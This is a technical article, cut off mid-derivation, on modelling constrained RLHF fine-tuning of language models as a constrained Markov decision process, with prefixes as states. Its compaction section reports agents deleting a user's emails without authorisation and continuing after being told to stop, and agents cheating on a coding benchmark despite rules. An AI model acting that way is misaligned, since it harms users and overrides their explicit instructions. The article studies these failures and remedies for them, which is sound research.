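# Text prefixes as Markov states in constrained language-model fine-tuning

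## Text generation, fine-tuning and safety limits: the background

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. It combines large language models, which write text one small piece at a time, with the theory of Markov decision processes, a branch of mathematics about making decisions in sequence. The two developed separately. The theory has exact theorems about limits of this kind, but they don't necessarily guarantee what a chatbot will write.

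### Tokens and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. The set of all tokens a model can use, called its vocabulary, is large but finite. NVIDIA (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as having a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and accepting up to 1,048,576 tokens of input.

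Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program generates text by sampling, which means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and now "the" has probability 0.77. The program repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

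The chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole response is likewise a product, with one factor per token. A prompt therefore has a distribution of possible responses, some common and some so rare that years of testing might never produce them.

The prompt together with all tokens produced so far is the prefix. (The prompt usually holds more than the user typed, since the company running a chatbot puts its own instructions in front.)

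### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task that involves a sequence of decisions. For example, someone might decide every hour whether to run an electric heater. The *state* is the condition of the room, cold or warm. The *actions* are "on" and "off". A *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A cold room with the heater on might be warm an hour later with probability 0.9, and a warm room with the heater off might stay warm with probability 0.6. The *reward* is 1 for a warm hour and 0 for a cold one. A *starting distribution* gives the probability that the room is cold at the start of the day.

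A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. "On when cold, off when warm" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every hour. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A state is Markov if the current state and the action together determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds no information. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. If the heater has a radiator that stays hot for a while, a room heated for three hours cools more slowly than a room heated for one, and the state "warm" no longer carries enough information. Adding the radiator's temperature to the state makes the condition hold again.

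Now suppose the heater uses one unit of electricity for each hour it is on, and the household wants to use at most eight units a day on average. Electricity is then the *cost* and eight units is the *limit*. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, the heater can use fourteen units on a freezing day if milder days make up for it.

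*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways in which text generation fits this scheme. In the token-level process, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition just appends that token to the prefix. The language model is the policy. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) adds cost functions to this process and so treats safe text generation as a CMDP. In the response-level view, the state is the prompt, the action is a whole response, and the process ends after one decision. The starting distribution in both is the distribution of prompts. Formulas for fine-tuning mostly use the response-level view because the score usually arrives only once the response is complete.

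### Fine-tuning from human feedback

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model is good at continuing text but not especially good at answering people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn it into an assistant, and it has three steps.

In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses high probability. This works when someone can write a good response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that for qualities such as harmlessness, politeness or tone, there is often no single correct response to copy, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to write the ideal one.

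The second step therefore uses comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of people preferring the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where the gap g is the first response's reward minus the second's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until its gaps match the choices people made. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

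The third step is the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards responses with high scores. The trouble is that the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, cite earlier work in which maximising the reward directly made the responses worse. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood after the first step:

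$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training distribution 𝒟, *y* is a response, *r* is the reward model's score, π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

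D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the trained policy, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The divergence is larger when the policy moves towards text the reference model would rarely write. In the earlier four-word example, a policy that always continues with "all" has a divergence of ln(1/0.44), or 0.82, while a policy that always continues with "that" has a divergence of ln(1/0.08), or 2.53.

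Lambert derives an exact solution to this objective in *Lecture 10*. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 1, if one response scores five points below another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 148. Because an exponential is never zero, any response that the reference model could produce remains possible, however badly it scores.

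Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents now leave out the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Those recipes tend to use rewards that a program can check, which are harder to exploit than a reward model. Work on constrained fine-tuning has generally kept the penalty.

### Separating help from harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice, although one reward model could in principle cover everything people want from a response, including both. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early case in which some models were trained too far towards harmlessness and not far enough towards helpfulness, which greatly limited their use. The likely reason is that a model can probably score well on hostile prompts by doing little more than recognising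 them and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being useful.

The same conflict occurs within reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 of them, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons and some on both. Of the test cases that at least one of the specialised models judged correctly, the mixed models got only 57% right on tests of helpfulness and 62% on tests of harmlessness. Reward models trained on harmlessness alone scored the refusal higher in 99% of cases where refusing was right, but scored the answer higher in only 6% of cases where answering was right. The models came from two families of small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the 6% figure is a reason not to train a language model on such a score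 alone.

Confusion can start even earlier, when annotators compare responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. To choose the better response, an annotator must first decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different annotators will decide differently. Dai and colleagues instead asked separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmful, and trained a separate model on the answers to each question. The model that estimates harm is called the cost model, and its output is the cost.

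A developer who scores helpfulness and safety separately has to combine the two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5, scoring each between 0 and 1 and multiplying them. A clear violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. In less clear cases, higher helpfulness can make up for lower safety. A borderline response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 gets 0.45, while a perfectly safe one with helpfulness 0.4 gets 0.40. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the safety cost from the reward allows the same trade-off, and somebody has to guess the multiple.

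A limit works differently. The developer states how much harm is acceptable and asks for the most helpful policy that stays within it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d$$

The first part is the RLHF objective from above. The new part is the constraint, where *c* is the cost model's score for a response and *d* is the limit. Both expectations are over prompts from the training distribution and responses sampled from the policy. Helpfulness corresponds to warmth in the earlier heater problem, and harm corresponds to electricity. Details vary between papers (the KL term is sometimes a second constraint, and the limit is sometimes written τ), but the form is settled. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained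 RLHF objective.

### What counts as a guarantee

Papers on constrained fine-tuning often mention safety guarantees. In the mathematical sense, a guarantee is a statement about a specific quantity, for specific inputs, that follows from stated assumptions. If the quantity, inputs or assumptions change, the result is a different guarantee or no guarantee.

After training, the method of Chittepu and colleagues tests the new model on prompts held back from training. It computes an upper bound on the model's expected cost and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing a model over the limit is at most δ, a number the developer picks in advance, such as 0.05.

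The theorem concerns the expected cost, as scored by a learned cost model, on prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Its main assumptions are that the test prompts are independent draws and that there are enough of them for the average cost to be approximately normally distributed. Setting δ = 0.05 means that the whole procedure has a 5% chance of passing a model whose average cost is too high. It does not mean that 95% of responses are safe. A model that passes correctly may still occasionally write something terrible without contradicting the theorem.

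Users would like a guarantee that their own conversation will stay within a limit on harm, whatever they type. No single conversation has that guarantee, even though text generation can be treated as a constrained Markov decision process, and mathematicians have proved a good deal about those. The prefix can serve as the Markov state because it contains all the text that the model reads before it computes the next token's probabilities, and the limit on harm is the constraint.

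## The prefix as a Markov state: what holds by definition and where it fails

The prefix is a Markov state, and the proof takes a few lines. The result is weaker than it sounds, because almost any process is Markov if its state is its entire history. It also may not hold for real systems, many of which delete or rewrite text as they go.

### The token-level process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state of the token-level process before token *t* as the prefix *s*ₜ = (*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the response tokens. The action *a*ₜ is the next token, and the next state is *s*ₜ ∥ *a*ₜ, where ∥ means "followed by".

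*Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of unfinished responses, adds that the process also ends if the text reaches a maximum length, and that the reward comes only at the end. A cost for the whole response can come then too.

The proof consists of writing down the probability of the next state given everything that has happened:

$$P(s_{t+1}=s'\mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s'=s_t\,\|\,a_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

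The next state depends only on *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ, so the process is Markov. Each state and action lead to exactly one next state, so the process is deterministic. The model receives the whole state as input, so the process is fully observed. The reward and the cost must also depend only on the current state and action, and they do, because the last prefix and the end token together contain the whole prompt and response.

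"Deterministic" here describes only what happens after the model has picked a token, and the choice of token is still random. Appending the token always works, unlike switching on the heater in the heater example, which might fail to warm the room.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) rules out using only the latest token as the state, because it carries too little of the history. The next state would be as predictable as before, since it would be whatever token the model picks next, but the model's probabilities and the score of the response both depend on much more than one token. With text, then, the test of a proposed state is whether the model's probabilities, the reward or the cost depend on anything outside it.

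### One decision or many

The response-level view, called a contextual bandit, treats the whole response as one decision. It allows the same policies as the token-level process. Multiplying a token-level policy's next-token probabilities gives the probability of each response, and division converts response probabilities back into next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a response-level policy assigns probability 0.5 to "Take two", 0.2 to "Take none" and 0.3 to "Ask a doctor". The first token is then "Take" with probability 0.7, and after "Take" the next token is "two" with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The same method works for any distribution over responses of limited length.

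If the rewards along a response add up to *r*(*x*, *y*) and the costs add up to *c*(*x*, *y*), every policy has the same expected reward and cost in both views. The KL penalty is also the same, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The same policies therefore stay within the cost limit, and the same ones are best. *ArCHer* (2024) gives a related result for tasks with several utterances, where any policy that writes token by token has the same value at the token and utterance levels.

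Discounting can break this agreement. Many versions of the theory multiply a reward or cost that arrives after *t* steps by γ^*t*, where γ is a number a little below 1. *Hista and Numca* sets γ to 1, but Chen and colleagues start from the discounted version when they treat text as a CMDP. With γ = 0.99 and one step per token, a cost of 10 that arrives after 500 tokens counts as 0.07. A policy could therefore satisfy a limit on discounted cost by producing harmful text late in a long response.

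Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the token-level process is hardly a sequential problem when the state is a list of past tokens and the reward comes at the end, because choosing tokens then merely assembles one large action. They examine GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against one another and credits every token of a response equally. They show mathematically that, under these assumptions, GRPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with training making correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely. In their tests on mathematical problems, the two methods performed about equally well.

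That argument depends on splitting the credit evenly, which an algorithm doesn't have to do. Each prefix also has a value, the expected final score if the model continues from there. Rafailov and colleagues show that a model trained directly on people's comparisons contains this kind of information. Responses improved when they used it in a beam search, which extends several promising partial responses at once. So the token-level view doesn't change which policy is best, but it lets an algorithm judge or redirect a response before it is finished.

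### Why the property is cheap

In the heater example, the state became Markov once it included the radiator's temperature. A complete log of past temperature readings and heater settings would also have worked, even if the person keeping it didn't know about the radiator. Using the prefix as the state works the same way, because it contains every token so far.

*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) covers the general case, in which a rule Φ turns a history into a state. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, Φ can keep only the current board. For moving objects in classical physics, their positions at two consecutive moments are enough. Hutter calls a rule that keeps the whole history "always sufficient but not very useful", because it is difficult or impossible to learn how the environment behaves after each separate history.

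A later paper, Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, states exactly when a summary of history is Markov. For every action *a*, and for any two histories *h* and *h̃* with Φ(*h*) = Φ(*h̃*),

$$P(s',r'\mid h,a)=P(s',r'\mid \tilde h,a)$$

where *s′* is the next state and *r′* the next reward. In other words, if a rule merges two histories into one state, those histories must have the same prospects. A rule that keeps the whole history never merges anything, so there is nothing to compare and the condition holds automatically. Passing this test isn't much of a distinction anyway. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out that many different rules can pass it for the same environment.

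Each transition adds one token to the prefix, so no prefix can occur twice within a response. Each prefix after the prompt also has exactly one predecessor. The prefixes that can follow a prompt therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Each prefix branches into as many new prefixes as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length.

In chess, different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. For example, White can bring out the two knights in either order and reach the same board, provided Black's replies are the same. A chess program needs the board and a few extra facts, such as whether castling is still allowed. If White has won 600 of 1,000 games that reached a certain position, that is good evidence about the next game to reach it, whatever the order of moves.

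Experience with prefixes doesn't accumulate in this way. Hutter (2014) notes that no history ever repeats, which rules out any method that learns by counting visits to a state. This claim is slightly too strong for text, because a developer can run the same prompt a thousand times and the first few tokens will often recur. After a few hundred tokens, though, nearly every prefix is new.

The prefixes "The maximum dose is 20 mg" and "The maximum dose is 20mg" differ by one space, so they are different states with different trees of continuations. A policy could produce careful text after one and reckless text after the other, and the process would still be Markov. In practice, a language model usually treats them alike because the same network weights process both, and fine-tuning would hardly work otherwise. The Markov property doesn't imply this similarity, which depends on the network and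 its training data and has to be established by experiments.

Smaller states do exist for simple costs. If the cost is 1 when a response contains a certain banned token and 0 otherwise, a single bit recording whether the token has appeared is enough to compute the cost. It is hard to think of a comparably small record for "gives dangerous medical advice". A small state might still work there, because Hutter's main result in 2014 covers groupings that are not Markov. If histories in a group have nearly the same values for each action under the best policy, a small process built from the groups still gives a nearly optimal policy. Someone would have to find such a grouping for harmful text and show that it meets this condition.

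### What happens to partial observation

In many decision problems, the decision maker can't observe the state. For example, a heater's thermostat may be in the hall when the bedroom's temperature is what matters. A partially observed Markov decision process describes such cases. The latest reading may not be enough to act well on, and *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) allows the decision maker to use every past observation and action.

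When the state is the whole history, a policy that uses the whole history is an ordinary Markov policy. A language model is such a policy because it conditions each token on the whole prefix. It therefore doesn't need a separately designed memory to select which parts of the text to keep, and no other policy could do better by using more of the text.

With prefixes as states, the other difficulties come back as a problem of size, because a policy needs a sensible action after every possible conversation. *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual alternative to storing the history, called a belief state. This is a list of probabilities, one for each possible hidden state. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities after each observation, but the list never gets longer. If the only hidden fact is whether a user is a pharmacist or a poisoner, the belief state reduces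 to one number, such as a 98% chance that the user is a pharmacist, and the policy only needs a sensible action for each value of that number.

Computing the 98% would require a good model of how pharmacists and poisoners write, which nobody has. Leaving the inference to the network is therefore reasonable, but there is no guarantee that the network makes it correctly.

### When a system deletes or rewrites the text

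Everything so far concerns one response that fits in the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can read at once. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) analyse generation that continues after the window is full, with each new token pushing out the oldest one.

The contents of the window are still Markov, because the next window depends only on the present one and the new token. They no longer form a tree, since there are finitely many full windows and the process must eventually return to one. Zekri and colleagues prove that in the long run the probability of each window settles at a value that doesn't depend on the prompt. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, settling took about 300 steps at an ordinary sampling temperature. Real responses end, and some windows now hold a million tokens, so this long-run behavior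 matters little in practice.

A more practical problem arises when an instruction at the start of the text, such as "never recommend a dose", slides out of the context window. The window then no longer determines whether a later reply breaks the instruction, so the cost is not a function of the state, although the Markov property still holds. Taking the full text as the state fixes the cost function, but the model reads only part of that text and so no longer fully observes the state.

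Agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a file system, often deal with a full context window by compaction. A program asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's explanation, reproduced by the software developer Willison, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It then kept running commands to clear out old emails while Yue typed messages telling it to stop.

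Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agents deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. The diagnosis is Yue's own.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the scripted message restated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions. A missing state variable can't explain those 13, because the instruction was in the prefix.

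Hutter's condition shows what goes wrong in the other cases. Suppose one user asked for old emails to go and another asked only for suggestions, and the two summaries come out identical. Compaction has merged two histories into one state. Deleting ten emails costs nothing in the first case and a great deal in the second, so the cost is not a function of the state. The model's next token still depends only on the text in front of it, which means that generation remains Markov. (If the whole compaction counts as one step, the transition is no longer deterministic, since the model samples the summary.)

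Larger models have the same problem to varying degrees. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so an omitted rule can rarely be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

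Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a lost requirement by rereading its own files, but the conversation is often the only record of a prohibition.

The evidence that rules disappear is stronger than the evidence that their disappearance causes violations. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they started. The causal evidence comes mainly from Wang and colleagues, who also tested a remedy. They extracted users' standing instructions separately and appended them to each summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, compared with an average of 17% under ordinary compaction. Appending the instructions is the text equivalent of adding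 the radiator's temperature to the state. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose going further by keeping safety rules in a separate record and checking against it before every critical action.

Some systems also delete a model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering, once a turn is over. Generation is Markov before and after the deletion if the state is the full prefix, which includes the notes until they are deleted. The visible conversation alone is not a Markov state while the notes are in use, because two runs with the same visible text but different notes can have different next-token probabilities.

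When Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. PaperBench measures task success, so these results don't show how the deletion affects safety.

### When the same text can mean different things

A vocabulary may contain "unsafe" as one token and also "un" and "safe" as two, so the model can write the same word in two ways. Because the model reads tokens rather than letters, it may continue differently after each. The proof holds when the state is the token sequence, but the Markov property can fail when the state is the visible string, since the probabilities of what follows depend on how the string was split into tokens, which isn't visible in the string itself.

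The way a word is split into tokens also matters when limiting the probability of that word. Suppose the model writes "unsafe" as one token with probability 0.02, and writes "un" with probability 0.01, followed by "safe" half the time. The total probability of the word is then 0.025, and a limit has to count every way of writing it. Both versions harm a reader equally, but a cost model that takes tokens as input could score them differently.

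Harm can also depend on facts that never enter the text. Chen and colleagues mention that safety constraints are hard to specify by hand partly because they depend on context. A pharmacist and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose and receive the same answer. Text generation remains Markov and fully observed, because the transitions are deterministic and the model reads every token. But the true cost is not a function of the prefix, because it depends on who is asking, which the prefix doesn't show.

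The standard fix is to replace the true cost with its average given the prefix. If one in a thousand people asking is a poisoner, and answering has a cost of 100 for the poisoner and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.1. This makes the process a proper CMDP again, and its expected cost is correct as long as the one-in-a-thousand figure is. But the prefix is identical in all of these conversations, so it can't be used to distinguish the one with a cost of 100 from the rest.

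## What constrained decision theory proves about text generation

With that averaged cost, text generation is a CMDP, so the theorems about CMDPs apply to it. They show how to find the most helpful policy within a limit on expected harm. For fine-tuning with a KL penalty, they also give a formula for that policy, which can be used to calculate how often the policy will still write something harmful.

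### Visit frequencies

A policy's expected reward is awkward to calculate directly because each choice affects which states come later. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) uses visit frequencies instead. A visit frequency is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state.

In the heater example, the policy "on when cold, off when warm" leaves the room cold with the heater on for an average of about 7.4 hours a day, and warm with the heater off for about 16.6. The policy earns a reward of 16.6 a day and uses 7.4 units of electricity, within the limit of eight. Every policy's expected reward and cost are calculated this way, by multiplying the frequency of each combination of state and action by a fixed number and adding the results.

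Not every set of frequencies is possible, since a process can't leave a state more often than it arrives there. For a process that eventually ends, and without discounting, the whole problem is

$$\max_{\nu\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

$$\text{and}\quad\sum_{a}\nu(s',a)=\mu(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

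Here ν(*s*, *a*) is the visit frequency, μ(*s′*) is the probability of starting in *s′*, and *P* gives the transition probabilities. The objective and constraints are linear in ν, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. The solution also gives a policy, which takes action *a* in state *s* with probability ν(*s*, *a*) divided by the total visit frequency of *s*.

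*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses the same division to prove that memory doesn't help. Start from any policy, even one that remembers the whole past, and compute a new policy from its visit frequencies. The new one looks only at the current state but has the same frequencies, and so the same expected reward and cost. (With prefixes as states, there is nothing left to remember anyway.)

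For text, the programme is large but otherwise simple. A response passes through each prefix at most once, so ν(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the text begins with *s* followed by *a*. The second condition then requires the probability of a prefix to equal the total probability of its continuations. The programme therefore reduces to choosing a probability for every complete response to every prompt.

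In an example small enough to solve by hand, there is one prompt, the vocabulary consists of the tokens *a* and *b*, and every response has two tokens. The responses *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only *bb* is harmful, with a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, the best policy gives *bb* probability 0.05, the most the limit allows, and *ba* probability 0.95. Its expected reward is 3.05. The policy always starts with *b*, then writes *a* with probability 0.95 and *b* with probability 0.05.

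### Why the best policy randomises

Without a limit, a Markov decision process like this one always has an optimal policy that never randomises. With the limit, the best policy that never randomises always writes *ba*, which earns a reward of 3 and uses none of the 0.05 allowance. The randomising policy earns more only because it sometimes picks the harmful response.

Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that a problem with *M* constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most *M* more actions than one that never randomises. With one constraint, the policy can choose randomly between two tokens after one prefix and write a fixed token after each of the others. In the example, the random choice comes after *b*.

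Developers may still dislike randomized policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that when chance decides what each customer sees, results are hard to explain or reproduce, and it is unclear who is accountable for them. But ruling out randomness can greatly reduce the reward, and it makes the problem harder to solve. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

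### Putting a price on harm

A developer can also replace the limit with a price. Let λ, the multiplier, be the price per unit of cost, and define

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a policy within the limit, the bracketed term is zero or negative, so *L* is at least as large as the policy's expected reward. The highest value of *L* over all policies, written *D*(λ), is therefore an upper bound on the best expected reward within the limit. The bound depends on λ, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes it lowest. Strong duality holds if this lowest bound equals the best expected reward within the limit.

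Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) with bounded rewards have zero duality gap if at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The proof relies on visit frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies, expected reward and expected cost all lie at any chosen point between theirs. If the limit is loosened in equal steps, each step therefore adds no more to the best reward than the one before. λ is the slope of the best reward plotted against the limit, taken at the chosen limit. In the example the best reward is 3 + *d*, so λ = 1.

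Paternain and colleagues work with discounted rewards, but undiscounted totals suit text better. For undiscounted totals, Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the linear programme and its dual have the same optimum under suitable conditions.

Slater's condition is usually easy to meet with text. If refusals have zero cost and the limit is above zero, a model that refuses everything is strictly below the limit. But the theorem doesn't apply when the limit is zero and no response has a negative cost, because no policy can then be strictly below the limit. Users might want this limit most, since it requires that the model never give a response with a positive cost.

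Limits just above zero are also difficult. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) study how many samples it takes to learn a nearly optimal policy that fully meets a constraint on an expected value. They prove that for any method this number must grow with 1/ζ², where ζ is the furthest that any policy can get below the limit. In the example ζ equals the limit, so lowering the limit from 0.05 to one in a million would multiply the number by 2.5 billion. This figure doesn't carry over to language models, because the samples are used to learn unknown transition probabilities, and with text the transitions are known.

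The right λ does not always identify the best policy. At λ = 1, the reward of *bb* minus the penalty for its harm is 4 − 1 = 3, the same as for *ba*. Always writing *bb* therefore maximises *L* just as well as the best policy does, although its harm is twenty times the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that such ties occur whenever the best policy has to randomise.

### The solution with a KL penalty

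The KL penalty removes the tie. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, study the constrained RLHF objective, assume Slater's condition, and derive the best policy for any given price:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

*Z*_λ(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt *x* sum to one. The solution is the one Lambert derives for ordinary RLHF, with the reward *r* replaced by *r* − λ*c*.

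Each value of the Lagrange multiplier has exactly one best policy, so there can be no tie. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the loss from using any other policy is exactly β times its KL divergence from the best one. With the right multiplier, the unconstrained and constrained problems therefore have the same solution.

To find that price, Huang and colleagues minimise the dual function, which also has a formula:

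$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\big]\Big]+\lambda d$$

The formula needs only responses from the reference model and their scores, so a developer can estimate the price before training anything. (The more common approach, primal-dual training, adjusts the price and the model together.)

In the four-response example, let the reference model give each response probability 0.25 and let β = 1. Without a limit, *bb* has a weight of e⁴, or 54.6, against a total of 30.2 for the other three responses, so its probability is 0.644. The limit of 0.05 requires odds of 1 to 19. The penalty λ must therefore reduce the odds of *bb* by a factor of 34.4, which gives λ = ln 34.4, or about 3.54.

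| Response | Reward | Cost | Reference | No limit (λ = 0) | Limit 0.05 (λ ≈ 3.54) | Limit one in a million (λ ≈ 14.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.032 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| *ab* | 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.087 | 0.232 | 0.245 |
| *ba* | 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.632 | 0.665 |
| *bb* | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.050 | 0.000001 |

Strong duality is easy to check here. *D*(λ) is 3.05 at λ = 0, 2.34 at λ = 2, 2.25 at λ = 3.54 and 2.28 at λ = 5, so λ = 3.54 gives the lowest bound. The policy at that λ has an expected reward of 2.65 and a KL penalty of 0.40, and the difference of 2.25 equals the bound.

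The best policy writes *bb* exactly as often as the limit allows. In general, if the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, the expected cost at the optimum equals the limit. A developer who sets the limit at 0.05 but hopes for much less will get 0.05 if the best policy without a limit would exceed it.

### From whole responses to next tokens

The formula gives probabilities for whole responses, but a language model needs a probability for each next token. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, derive these for ordinary rewards, and putting *r* − λ*c* in place of the reward covers the constrained case. The calculation runs backwards through the tree of prefixes. A complete response has the value *V* = *r* − λ*c*. The value of a shorter prefix comes from the values one token further on:

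$$V(s)=\beta\ln\sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s\,\|\,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(V(s\,\|\,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

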